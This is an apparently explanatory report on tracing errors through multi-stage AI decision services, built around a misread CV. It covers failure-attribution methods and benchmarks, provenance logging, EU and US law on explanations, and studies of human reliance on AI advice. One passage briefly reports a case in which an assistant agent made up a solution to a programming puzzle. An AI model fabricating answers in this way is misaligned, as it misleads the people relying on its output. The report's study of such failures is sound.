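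This credit depends on the order of the corrections. For the CV with two mistakes, correcting text recognition first leaves the decision unchanged. Correcting extraction next produces the invitation, so extraction gets all the credit. If extraction were corrected first, text recognition would get the credit instead. The Shapley values used for feature attribution would average over both orders and give each stage half the credit.

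The prediction is also less reliable than a real rerun, because the steps after i still contain the agents' responses to the original mistake. In one of the paper's cases, a web-searching agent returned incomplete definitions for a programming puzzle, a planning agent passed them on, and an assistant made up a solution. DCFA attributed the failure to the made-up solution, because correcting it helped most in the simulation. This attribution is sensible, but nobody reran the system to confirm it.

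*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) has the agents audit themselves. Each agent reviews the log from its own position and votes privately on which components were at fault. In the full version, the agents also share their reviews and question one another before voting.

The table gives results on Who&When for these methods and for two recent models that Zheng and colleagues simply prompted to examine the log step by step.

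| Method | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHIEF, without the correct answer | 68.8% | 45.6% | 72.4% | 29.3% |
| CHIEF, with the correct answer | 76.8% | 52.0% | 77.6% | 29.3% |
| DCFA, with the correct answer, best model for each set | n/a | 53.2% | n/a | 24.1% |
| POIROT, full version, without the correct answer | 57.9% | n/a | n/a | n/a |
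| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Opus 5, prompted | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The comparison is loose because the methods were tested on different sets of logs. CHIEF and DCFA used all 184 logs, while POIROT used 121 of the short ones. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so a single long log would change the score by 3.6 percentage points. Even so, simple prompts with recent models did about as well as elaborate methods built on older models. No method in the table identified the right step in much more than half of the short logs.

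An older method called FAMAS reruns the task many times and looks for actions that tend to accompany failure, much as SETA does with components. On long logs, it identified the right step in 41.4% of cases when it had access to the correct answer. According to Wang, Wu and colleagues, FAMAS used about eight times as many tokens per long log as CHIEF, and it finds correlations rather than causes.

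POIROT scored 57.9% and a single evaluator using the same language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 30.6%, but the scoring favoured POIROT. Its final step selects as many components as were really at fault, which on Who&When is always one. The evaluator had to choose how many to name, and scored nothing unless its answer matched exactly. Choosing one agent at random would have been right about 36% of the time, more often than the evaluator was. The whole-log method from 2025 scored 59.5% in Wang, Wu and colleagues' table, so POIROT's result isn't clear evidence that agents judge a log better than an outsider does.

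POIROT's comparisons between versions of its own procedure are more informative, because every version uses the same rule for combining votes. In one test, the researchers simulated a trading firm with twelve agents and planted one fault per run. With DeepSeek, agents that reviewed the log and voted independently found the fault about 85% of the time. When they read one another's reviews before voting, accuracy fell to about 36%.

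Most of the reviews mentioned a harmless oddity in the logs, a data feed that reported financial results from the future. After reading the reviews, many agents added the analyst who handled that feed to their votes, and the group blamed that analyst instead of the actual source of the error. Letting the agents question one another brought accuracy back up to only 67%. Several reviewers can be useful, but each should give an opinion before seeing the others'.

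Several faults at once were much harder to attribute. In a simulated rehabilitation clinic with two or five planted faults, the full version of POIROT identified exactly the right set in at most 29% of runs, even though it was given the number of faults. A CV with two mistakes is also a multi-fault case. The text-recognition, extraction and scoring models could take part in such an audit only if they could read a log and write about it.

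### Whether models encode the faulty step without naming it

In their October 2026 study, Zheng and colleagues asked why language models do poorly at this task. A model might lack the information, or the information might be present in its internal activity but not affect its answer.

They tested this with *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained on the numbers a model computes as it reads. They took the model's internal state at the end of each step in a log, and trained the probe to separate steps that people had labelled as the cause of failure from all the others. In a new log, the predicted cause was the step with the highest probe score. They used seven small open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

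They also tried to carry the information into the model's written answer with a method they call *grafting*. It first finds the parts of the model that focus most on the faulty step and the parts that most influence the answer. It then gives the second group a signal that favours the step the first group focuses on. The table shows step accuracy for three of the models.

| Model and logs | Best of three prompts | Grafting | Probe |
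|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, short logs | 14.3% | 30.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 3B, short logs | 22.2% | 34.9% | 46.0% |
| Gemma 4B, short logs | 11.1% | 22.2% | 44.4% |
| Qwen 7B, long logs | 7.1% | 10.7% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3B, long logs | 7.1% | 25.0% | 28.6% |
| Gemma 4B, long logs | 7.1% | 17.9% | 21.4% |

The probes did better than every prompt for all seven models on both sets of logs. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode considerably more information about the faulty step than appears in their answers.

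The probes had an advantage, though, because unlike the prompted models, they were trained on labelled failures. A probe could learn that the labelled step tends to come early, or that a certain type of step is often to blame, even if the model's activations don't represent what went wrong in that log. Training a classifier on the same labels, with only each step's position and agent as input, would show how much of the gap these patterns explain. A probe can also be attached at dozens of places in a model, and with so few logs, the best place may score highest partly by luck.

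Grafting is better evidence that the information can affect the answer, since it changes what the model writes. It still relies on labelled logs to choose which parts of the model to connect. The practical value for builders is limited for now, because the probes on small models did slightly worse on short logs than GPT-5.6 Terra did with a prompt, and a company that buys access to a closed model usually can't see its internal states.

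### What a user can be told about one case

Only repairing and rerunning a case gives strong enough evidence to tell a user why it went wrong. For the CV with a single mistake, someone reads the page, corrects "1 year" to "11 years" in the transcript and reruns the later stages. If the result changes to an invitation, the service can tell the candidate, "We misread your 11 years of experience as 1. With this corrected, the service recommends an interview."

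The builder can do this even if another firm owns the text-recognition model, because it only has to replace that model's output. It also needs the stored intermediate outputs and access to the later stages. If a later stage is a language model that can give different answers to the same input, the builder should run the case several times both with and without the repair. If 3 in 10 unrepaired runs also end in an invitation, a single invitation after the repair is weak evidence that the repair changed the result.

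If repairing the mistake doesn't change the result, the mistake wasn't enough on its own to cause the rejection, but the candidate should still hear about it. The builder can then look for a second mistake and test both repairs together.

The averages from repair experiments and consistency checks help a builder decide which component to improve. They don't support a conclusion about one candidate, just as the scoring model's mistakes on 55 other CVs don't show that it made a mistake on this one.

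Methods that read logs give an answer for each case, but a service that reported the step they name would often be wrong. The best agent accuracy in the comparison was 82.1%, on long logs. That probably means 23 right answers out of 28, and with so few logs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 92%. Wang, Wang and colleagues advise using their method to assist human analysis, not replace it. A team could reasonably use such a method to choose which stage to repair first, then check that choice with a rerun.

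For the misread CV, the log would have to include the scan, because every stage after text recognition repeats "1 year".

For the candidate with two mistakes, naming only one stage would be misleading. The service could accurately tell them, "We misread your experience and missed your certificate. Correcting both mistakes changes the decision, but correcting only one does not."

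## What each stage should record and who must disclose it

Repairing one stage and rerunning the rest requires a record of what each stage received and produced. Such a record is usually called *provenance*. *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the web standards body W3C, gives a common way to write one.

The standard describes a history with three kinds of item. An *entity* is a thing with fixed aspects, such as a scan, a transcript or a score. An *activity* takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities, so a run of a model is an activity. An *agent* bears some responsibility for what happened, and can be a person, a company or a piece of software. Named relations connect the items. For the first stage of the CV service, they would be:

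- used (text recognition, scan)
- wasGeneratedBy (transcript, text recognition)
- wasDerivedFrom (transcript, scan)
- wasAssociatedWith (text recognition, OCR engine)
- actedOnBehalfOf (OCR engine, supplier)

The extraction stage then uses the same transcript, which links its record to this one. The chain becomes a single graph that someone can trace back from the rejection to the page.

### Turning a record into an explanation

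Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues worked with the UK's data protection regulator to generate explanations from such graphs (*Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance*, 2020). They built a simulated lender whose model predicts the probability that a borrower won't repay. The lender rejects applications above 50%, approves those up to 20%, and sends the rest to a simulated loan officer.

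In the published example, the inputs were the application, a credit history from one agency and a credit score from another. The model estimated the probability at about 35% and recommended approval, but the officer rejected the application. Feature attribution would have explained only the model's recommendation, which the lender didn't follow, while the graph shows where the decision changed and who changed it.

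The full graph contains far too much detail for an applicant. Huynh and colleagues therefore wrote a query and a sentence template for each type of question. The query finds the relevant part of the graph, and ordinary software puts the details into the template. For example, an applicant who asks whether a machine alone made the decision learns that an officer reviewed it and which documents the officer used.

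Huynh and colleagues worked with experts from the regulator to identify 13 types of question, such as where the lender got its data and who chose that data. The prototype answers eight. Three of the others concern fairness or bias, for which the researchers found no agreed definitions. The last two concern how people set the approval threshold and how often they recheck the system, which a log of the software's activity doesn't record. The researchers left it to later work to test whether applicants would understand the answers.

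In *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022) turned this into a general procedure and tried it on simulated credit-card and school-place decisions. The main service logs its data at each decision, and a separate service builds the graph only when someone needs an explanation. The researchers chose templates over generative AI because legally required explanations must be precise and not misleading. The engineering work took as little as two hours per sentence.

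One of their sentences for rejected card applicants states that the bank used the application and a credit score from an outside agency. That tells the applicant about the earlier stage, which an explanation of the bank's model might leave out, but it doesn't help her judge whether the agency's score was right.

### The record for the misread CV

The core of the PROV standard doesn't cover a few details the CV service needs, such as confidence and omissions, but builders can add their own. The table shows an invented record for the CV whose 11 years of experience became 1. Its confidence figures for text recognition come from the fainter scan described earlier.

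| Field | Text recognition | Field extraction | Scoring | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input reference | Scan 71, page 1 | Transcript 71 | Fields 71 | Score 71 and its main factor |
| Model version | OCR engine 4.2 | Extractor 2.0 | Scorer 7 | Language model, June release; instruction 12 |
| Output | "1 year" | Experience: 1 | 30 points, reject | "Rejected for little experience" |
| Evidence | Coordinates of line 14 on the page | Line 14 of the transcript | Attribution: experience strongly negative | Main factor: experience |
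| Confidence | "1 year" 55%, "11 years" 45% | 98% | 95% | None given |
| Omissions | None detected | No field for the reasons behind gaps | No access to the scan | No access to the scan, transcript or other fields |
| Supplier | Outside firm A | The service's builder | Outside firm B | Outside firm C |

To check the rejection, someone starts at the right and follows the input references to the left. The reason matches the main factor, the low score matches the experience field, and the field matches line 14 of the transcript. The coordinates then lead to a strip of the scan that reads "11 years", which doesn't match the transcript. This is the first mismatch, so the text-recognition model made the mistake.

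The confidence row would have raised suspicion before anyone opened the scan, because the engine scored "11 years" almost as high as the reading it output. But someone could still trace the reading back to the page if its confidence had been 99.9%, because tracing requires only the input references, the outputs and the coordinates.

The model versions matter because, in the next step, someone changes the transcript to "11 years" and reruns the later stages. If firm B has replaced its scorer since the rejection, the new score may differ for that reason alone. For a language-model call, the record also has to identify the instruction, since a few added words could change what the call passed on in earlier experiments.

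The builder should store the corrected transcript as a new entity and keep the old one. PROV calls the relation between them a revision. Overwriting the error would leave a record in which a candidate with 11 years of experience was rejected for having too little, and nobody could tell why.

### What a record cannot show

A complete record can still contain a mistake that no later stage contradicts. In the record above, the stages after text recognition all use the misread figure, so their agreement isn't evidence that the figure is right.

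A record also doesn't establish what influenced an output. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used that paint while making the picture, but the picture doesn't derive from it. Similarly, a log may show that the scoring model received the name of the candidate's university, but the name may not have affected the score. The standard lets whoever writes the record decide whether one thing derives from another, so a "wasDerivedFrom" link is a claim that needs a test, such as changing the university and running the model again.

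Such tests are harder when later stages involve chance, as language-model calls often do. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, shows why with an invented chain of four steps:

- Steps 1 and 3 have no effect on the result.
- Step 2 gives 0 or 1 with equal probability.
- Step 4 copies step 2 nine times out of ten and reverses it the tenth time.
- The result is the average of steps 2 and 4.

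In the run being explained, steps 2 and 4 both gave 1, so the result was 1. The test draws a new output for one step, reruns the steps after it, and measures how much the result changes on average.

| Step redrawn | Later steps make new random draws | Later steps reuse the original draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 3 (no effect) | −0.05 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

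Rerunning everything after step 1 with new random draws repeats step 2's coin toss, which makes step 1 look exactly as important as step 2. Reusing the original draws removes this false effect, so the record must include those draws or the seed, the number software uses to generate them.

Even then, an effect of zero doesn't prove that a step did nothing. Suppose the original run was one of the one in ten in which step 4 reverses step 2. If a is step 2's output, the result is

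½ × a + ½ × (1 − a) = ½

whatever a is. The two routes from step 2 to the result cancel, so the test gives zero for a step that plainly matters. Someone who has the original draws can see that step 4 reversed its input and recognise the cancellation.

Mahale proves these results for a made-up chain and has published a plan for an experiment on a real one, but hasn't run the experiment. He adds that a stored seed may not be enough to reproduce a hosted language model's output, which can also vary with how a busy server groups requests. For such a stage, the stored output is the only reliable evidence of what it originally produced.

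Keeping all this also reduces the candidate's privacy. The record contains her CV, several copies of her details and the service's judgements about her, and data protection law limits how long a company may keep this information. Mahale's proposal to keep the record for ten years raises this conflict, and he does not resolve it.

### When other firms run the stages

Three of the four columns in the CV record depend on outside firms. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that most proposals for making companies accountable assume that one organisation built the system and can explain it. In a supply chain, each firm controls only its own part and depends on the others. Their example is a company that repackages Amazon's facial recognition as exam-monitoring software and sells it to universities. A student who disputes a result would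 naturally go to the university, which bought the software from a company that rents the model from Amazon.

The usual way of selling AI models adds to the difficulty. The supplier keeps the model on its own computers, and the customer sends in data and gets an answer back. Small customers typically have to accept a standard contract, so they have little power to demand extra fields in that answer. Cobbe and colleagues aim to move attention from single organisations to the chain, and they offer no technical or organisational remedy.

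A supplier can also change its model without changing anything the customer sees. Hopkins and colleagues note that a company which owns every stage can deal with a harmful update internally, while a customer further down may be unable to undo its effects. Wang, Liu and Huang cite research that found inconsistent results and risks from unannounced change in commercial image-recognition services. A builder can watch for such changes by sending the same few hundred test pages to the supplier every day and logging any difference in the results, though this won't show what changed in the model or why.

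Hopkins and colleagues describe another risk, *hidden interactions*. Suppose the builder buys a second text-recognition service to check the first. If both suppliers resell the same model, they will tend to misread the same line in the same way, and their agreement will look like confirmation. The supplier row in the record should therefore name the underlying model as well as the supplier, if the supplier is willing to disclose it.

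*Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain* (Balayn, Corti and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 71 people at ten private organisations that build or use language models. Interviewees said that technical details are hard to report because models change quickly, disclosure could help attackers, and some details are business secrets. A team that tested models for quality also lacked information about later stages. It needed to know who would use the models but had no way to find out from its place in the chain.

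The study also counted what people said they needed to know:

| Information | Share of interviewees who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Decisions made in designing the model | 53% |
| The system's reasons for an output | 47% |
| The model's limits | 22% |
| A way to trace errors and outputs | 9% |
| A log of inputs and outputs | 4% |
| Confidence for each output | 2% |

The items that would expose the misread CV rank at the bottom, and 4% of 71 is about three people. Their low ranking is weak evidence that firms don't need them, because the interviewers asked open questions about harm, explainability and transparency in general, and recruited people through their own contacts. Balayn and colleagues also warn against basing disclosure rules on what people think to ask for, because many interviewees lacked the knowledge to ask. Some who deployed AI systems said they didn't know what harms to look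 for. Still, a builder shouldn't expect customer demand to make suppliers offer these items.

Trade secrecy is a better reason to withhold a model's weights or training data than the fields in the CV record. Firm A could supply a version number, page coordinates and its second-best reading without revealing how the engine works. Confidence figures are more sensitive, because a competitor who collects enough of them can train an imitation on them. But a customer usually needs them only for the pages it has paid to process.

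### When a score counts as a decision

European law already gives people some access to what happened inside a chain. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, explains that in a chain it is hard to determine whether an earlier firm's score counts as a decision, since another firm acts on it.

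The Court of Justice of the European Union answered this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculated the probability that a person would meet future payments, and a bank used it to decide whether to lend. According to the law firm TLT, the bank refused "in almost all cases" when the score was poor. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it, in the wording quoted by another law firm, Michalsons, to make, carry out or end a contract.

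The court's reason fits staged services closely. If only the bank's refusal had counted, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain its score, leaving a gap in the applicant's protection. The bank would have had that duty but, like most customers of a supplier, didn't have the information.

So this rule can apply to an intermediate stage, depending on what the next firm does with the output. If employers reject nearly everyone who gets a low score from firm B, firm B may be making decisions about candidates under the GDPR. If recruiters often overrule the score, that is harder to argue, and a log of how often they did so would be important evidence. The ruling probably doesn't apply to firm A, even though its mistake caused the rejection, because the ruling concerned a prediction about a person and firm A only converts a picture into text. The German court still had to decide whether a national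 exemption allowed SCHUFA's scoring.

In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), the same court ruled in 2025 on what such a person must be told. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The GDPR entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the court took to mean the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed list of every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand either. Explaining how different data would have changed the result may be enough.

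That last suggestion works badly for the misread CV, because someone with 11 years of experience would be told to get more. The requirement to explain what was *actually* applied to her data seems more demanding, and could cover a step that changed "11" to "1". This is an inference, because the court didn't consider a chain of models.

The ruling also limits the use of trade secrets as an excuse for withholding information. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's. The authority or court therefore decides whether a supplier's secret can be kept from the candidate.

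The candidate has a simpler option that doesn't depend on either ruling. "Experience: 1" is personal data about her. Articles 15 and 16 of the GDPR let people obtain the data a company holds about them and have mistakes corrected, whether or not a machine made the decision. These rights cover every intermediate output that describes her, if someone kept it.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act places separate duties on the *provider*, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. Its strictest rules cover high-risk systems, including those listed in Annex III, such as AI that filters job applications, assesses job candidates or assesses creditworthiness.

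Most of these rules aren't in force yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect in July 2026 and postponed many of them because standards and national authorities weren't ready. The dates below come from Mahale and are for Annex III systems.

| Article | What it requires | Applies from | Does it reach intermediate stages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must log events automatically | 2 December 2027 | Only if the provider chooses to log them |
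| 13 | The provider must give deployers instructions that let them interpret the output | 2 December 2027 | In general terms, not for a particular case |
| 25 | The provider and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs | 2 December 2027 | Yes, for suppliers, but with no set record of each case |
| 86 | The deployer must explain its decision to the person affected | 2 August 2026 | No, only the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

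Article 25 comes closest to solving the supplier problem. It gives the CV service's builder a legal basis for asking firms A, B and C for version numbers, coordinates and notice of updates. But it protects trade secrets and exempts suppliers of free and open-source components other than general-purpose models, so the developers of an open OCR engine may not have to give the builder any of this. It can also make a customer the provider, for instance if the customer puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. These rules determine which firm has the duties, but they don't produce evidence about which stage failed.

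Mahale argues that the logging rule has a similar gap. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. Providers of other systems must log enough to identify risks and monitor the system as a whole, which they could do without recording what the text-recognition model read on a particular CV. The Commission has asked Europe's standards bodies to fill in the details, but it only asked them to cover everything in Article 12. A draft standard on logging was open for comment until August 2026. Drafts at that stage aren't public, so the standard may yet require more.

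The retention periods also differ widely. A provider must keep the technical documentation, including a description of how the components feed into one another, for ten years. Each firm has to keep only the logs it controls, for at least six months. If a candidate complains after seven months, the logs of her case may already have been deleted, even though the documentation still exists.

The candidate would rely on Article 86, which obliges the employer to explain what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. An explanation such as "The system recommended rejection because of little experience, and the recruiter agreed" might satisfy it. The article doesn't explicitly require an account of how the system produced its output, though someone could argue that an explanation based on a misread number isn't "clear and meaningful", as the article requires. The builder has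 much better access to the stages but owes the candidate nothing under this article.

For 16 months, then, people have a right to an explanation, but the Act requires nobody to keep the logs that could support one. That right may also be weaker than it looks, because Article 6, which decides which systems are high-risk, is in a postponed part of the Act. An employer could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027, and a court would have to settle that.

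### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law on credit is older and requires more specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to give the specific principal reasons for refusing credit. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The regulation covers lending, not hiring, but the same mistake can easily occur in lending. Suppose a text-recognition model reads an income of $71,000 on a payslip as $11,000, and the lender's model refuses the loan. The lender can give "insufficient income" as the reason, but not the score.

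That reason would also accurately describe what the lender's model considered. Regulation B therefore covers the factors the lender used but doesn't require an account of how an earlier stage read them. The applicant would probably spot the error only if the notice included the figure.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, has issued two circulars on how the regulation applies to AI. The first, from 2022, warned that lenders can't excuse a missing explanation by saying their model is too complex to understand. According to *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023), a footnote added that explanations from "approximate models" may not be accurate enough. This matters for chains because LIME is an approximate model, and joining several of its explanations adds further error. The second, from 2023, concerned the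 CFPB's sample form, which lists common reasons with checkboxes. According to *Pramana* (2026), a lender can't tick one of those boxes in place of the actual reason.

A lender should check the current status of both circulars before relying on them. They interpret Regulation B, and the agency can withdraw them without changing the regulation. The agency has changed its position before. Earlier guidance stressed the regulation's "built-in flexibility" and its compatibility with AI.

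A separate US duty does cover an intermediate stage. Huynh and colleagues point out that consumer reporting agencies must list the key factors that lowered a person's credit score. An applicant can therefore learn something about a score that a lender bought from another company. In Europe, the court had to close this gap by interpreting the law.

*Pramana* proposes going further by attaching a chain of checkable claims to each refusal. Every stated reason would point to a source, and the applicant or an examiner could repeat the check. For the misread payslip, the check would catch the error only if the lender chose the image of the payslip as the source, because the transcript contains the incorrect income of $11,000.

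## What people do when they are shown the stages

A record that traces the rejection back to the page helps only if someone follows it and notices the mismatch. Most recruiters will see a screen instead of the full record, and they have to decide quickly whether to accept the recommendation. In an experiment that compared several such screens, people who saw the stages made worse decisions than people who saw only the final advice.

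### Measuring reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, describe appropriate reliance as following advice when it is right and turning it down when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is *over-reliance*, and rejecting right advice is *under-reliance*. To measure them, researchers usually ask people to answer alone, show them the AI's advice, and let them change their answer. Two ratios then describe what people did:

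AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice

self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

A low first ratio is a sign of under-reliance, and a low second ratio is a sign of over-reliance.

In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) asked 108 people 20 questions each about meals for someone with diabetes. In 203 cases, the AI gave wrong advice after people had answered correctly. They kept their answer in 109 of these, so self-reliance was 0.54. In 481 cases, the AI gave right advice after people had answered incorrectly. They corrected their answer in 200 of these, so AI reliance was 0.42. Participants therefore relied on the AI too much in some cases and too little in others.

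Many studies also report *agreement*, the share of final answers that match the advice. Suppose the advice on ten true-or-false questions is right seven times, and two people each agree with it seven times. One accepts the seven right answers and rejects the three wrong ones, and scores 100%. The other accepts all three wrong answers but only four of the right ones, and scores 40%. Schöffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) stress this difference between how much people rely on a system and how good their decisions are in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*.

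### Four ways to show the same chain

*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested displays of a fact-checking chain. The first model, GPT-3.5, splits a claim into three smaller ones. A search tool finds Wikipedia passages for each, a second model judges each smaller claim from its passages, and the system combines the three judgements into a verdict of true or false. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They recruited 284 people online and gave each ten claims, seven of which the system judged correctly. They analysed data from 233 people after excluding those who failed an attention check, finished too quickly or gave unreliable or incomplete answers.

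Everyone first judged the claim from the same passages, then saw the system's advice and gave a final answer. The four groups differed in what else they saw or did:

- *Advice only*: People read all the passages on one page and then saw the final verdict.
- *Steps displayed*: The verdict came with the three smaller claims and the system's answer to each.
- *Steps checked*: People also judged each smaller claim from its own passages before they saw the system's answers.
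- *Documents rated*: People also rated how useful each passage was.

| Group | Accuracy | Agreement | AI reliance | Self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 71% | 80% | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Steps displayed | 67% | 83% | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Steps checked | 66% | 75% | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Documents rated | 62% | 72% | 0.52 | 0.46 |

The system alone would have scored 70%. The advice-only group was significantly more accurate than each of the other groups, and the group that rated documents was significantly less accurate than each of the others. The differences in how much the groups relied on the AI could be due to chance.

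He et al. predicted that displaying the steps would make people rely more on the system, and they describe the rise in agreement from 80% to 83% as significant. However, their results table lists no significant difference between those two groups, only that both agreed with the advice more often than the two groups that checked the steps. The lead author's dissertation, *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025), repeats both the sentence and the table. The data are public, so anyone can rerun the comparison.

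The fall in self-reliance from 0.73 to 0.47 is better evidence of over-reliance. People who saw the steps gave up right answers more often when the system was wrong. A plausible reason is that a verdict shown with three neat answers looks better supported than a verdict alone, even when one of those answers is wrong. This measure is rough, though, because each person received wrong advice on only three claims.

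### Where people lost accuracy

Averaging the published results for each claim shows where the groups lost accuracy:

| Group | Seven claims with right advice | Three claims with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 86% | 34% |
| Steps displayed | 86% | 24% |
| Steps checked | 80% | 34% |
| Documents rated | 74% | 32% |

Showing people the steps caused harm almost only on claims where the advice was wrong. Checking the steps removed that harm, but people then rejected more of the correct advice.

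He et al. conclude that checking the steps can help when the advice is misleading. On average, accuracy on these claims was higher when people checked the steps than when the steps were only displayed, but no higher than when people saw only the advice. Accuracy also varied a lot between claims. On a claim about a species of moth, where the system got one step wrong, accuracy was 9% with advice only and 26% with steps checked. On a claim about a hotel company, where it got two steps wrong, the figures were 33% and about 15%. Only three claims had misleading advice, so the average depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose.

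Compared with displaying the steps, checking them gained 10 points on claims with wrong advice and lost 6 on claims with right advice. If e is the system's error rate, checking pays off when

10 × e > 6 × (1 − e)

which means that e must be above 37.5%. The exact figure isn't reliable, but the calculation shows why a builder shouldn't ask people to check every stage of a mostly accurate service. Most of the checks would fall on results that are already right.

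### What checking costs

The people who rated documents reported significantly more mental effort than every other group, and more frustration than the advice-only group. They also judged the smaller claims less accurately than the group that checked the steps without rating anything, although the researchers had hoped that the ratings would make people read more carefully.

Across both checking groups, people judged 73% of the smaller claims correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would get all three parts of a claim right only 39% of the time (0.73 × 0.73 × 0.73). The real figure may be higher because mistakes tend to fall on the same difficult claims, and people could still follow the system's final advice. But people who check a chain stage by stage can accumulate errors, as the chain does.

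Some steps were also impossible to check. One claim, about a Wampanoag chief's service in the US Navy, had three parts, and the passages weren't enough to settle one of them. The system had judged the claim and all three parts correctly. People's accuracy was 80% with advice only, 63% with steps displayed and 50% with steps checked. A person who can't confirm one part has a reason to doubt the whole claim, even if the only fault is that the search tool found the wrong passage.

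A second claim had the same kind of gap but was false, so doubting it made people more likely to answer correctly. Accuracy was 87% with advice only and 84% with steps checked.

### People who judged the steps well

He et al. combined the two checking groups and split the participants into halves by how accurately they had judged the smaller claims. The more accurate half got 70% of the final answers right, compared with 58% for the other half. AI reliance was also higher in the more accurate half (0.59 compared with 0.41), while self-reliance was almost the same (0.56 and 0.55). The researchers suggest that checking the steps may help only people who can judge them well.

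This comparison doesn't show that better judgement of the steps caused better final answers, because nobody assigned people to the two halves. Someone who reads carefully will tend to do well at both judging the steps and giving the final answer. The two scores also overlap, since a person who judges all three parts correctly has almost worked out the final answer. Researchers could test for a cause by training a random half of the participants to judge the steps and checking whether their final answers improve.

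Even the more accurate half did no better than the advice-only group, which scored 71% with its less careful members included.

The experiment also differs from the CV service. Its smaller claims were largely independent, as He and colleagues acknowledge, so a mistake in one didn't affect the others, whereas the later stages of the CV service all repeat the misread figure. A recruiter who checked the experience field against the transcript would find that they match, and might then trust the rejection more. The participants were online workers paid five pence for each correct answer, and professional recruiters may behave differently.

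### Experts and planted errors

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested whether experts notice wrong scores from a judge of teaching videos made up of three language-model agents. The first agent watches the video and writes a report. The second scores factual accuracy and topic coverage from that report alone. The third watches the video in the role of the intended student and scores eight other qualities, such as pacing.

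Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the judge's scores and reasons, with a warning that the judge could be wrong. They didn't know that the researchers had replaced some scores with errors of at least two points on a five-point scale. The analysis covers 26 of these errors.

The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and with 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors.

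If recruiters did equally well on 1,000 CVs, 50 of which the service got wrong, they would catch 22 of the errors and miss 28. They would also object to 95 correct results, so fewer than one in five of their objections would be justified.

The 44% covers only errors that a person could verify from the video, because Dong and colleagues left out any that required outside knowledge. People who lack that knowledge can miss such errors. One biology video, for example, placed DNA copying in the wrong phase of cell division, a mistake that nobody had planted. The judge flagged it, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they scored alone. One commented that they didn't know enough to judge the point.

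Experts changed their own score in 21% of cases after seeing a planted error and in 17% after seeing a correct score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without revising their rating. However, an expert whose score was already sound should keep it when the AI is wrong, so a low revision rate isn't a failure in itself.

The paper is less clear about how often the planted errors misled people. It gives a figure of 17% "of revised ratings", which means about 11 scores moved in the wrong direction if it is a share of the scores that experts changed, or about 53 if it is a share of all their second-round scores.

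Where the researchers had altered nothing, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the judge's scores and reasons. Part of this improvement may have come from taking a second look. No group scored the videos again without the AI, so the researchers could not measure that effect separately.

The researchers planted the errors in the scores on the screen, not in the first agent's report, so the experts could compare each wrong score directly with the video. To check the misread CV in the same way, a recruiter would have to compare the experience field with the scan, which they can't do if the screen shows only the later stages.

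### When an explanation helps

Schöffer and colleagues note that extra support such as explanations has rarely brought the expected benefits. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that an explanation helped a great deal on one task but not on another.

In the first of three experiments, 27 people solved visual puzzles where they had to find a pattern's missing panel. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation of it. The explanation was either a paragraph from a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the picture that influenced the AI's answer.

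| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate, but their confidence did not rise. The explanation made them more confident without improving their accuracy, so researchers who had asked only how sure people felt would have concluded that the explanation worked.

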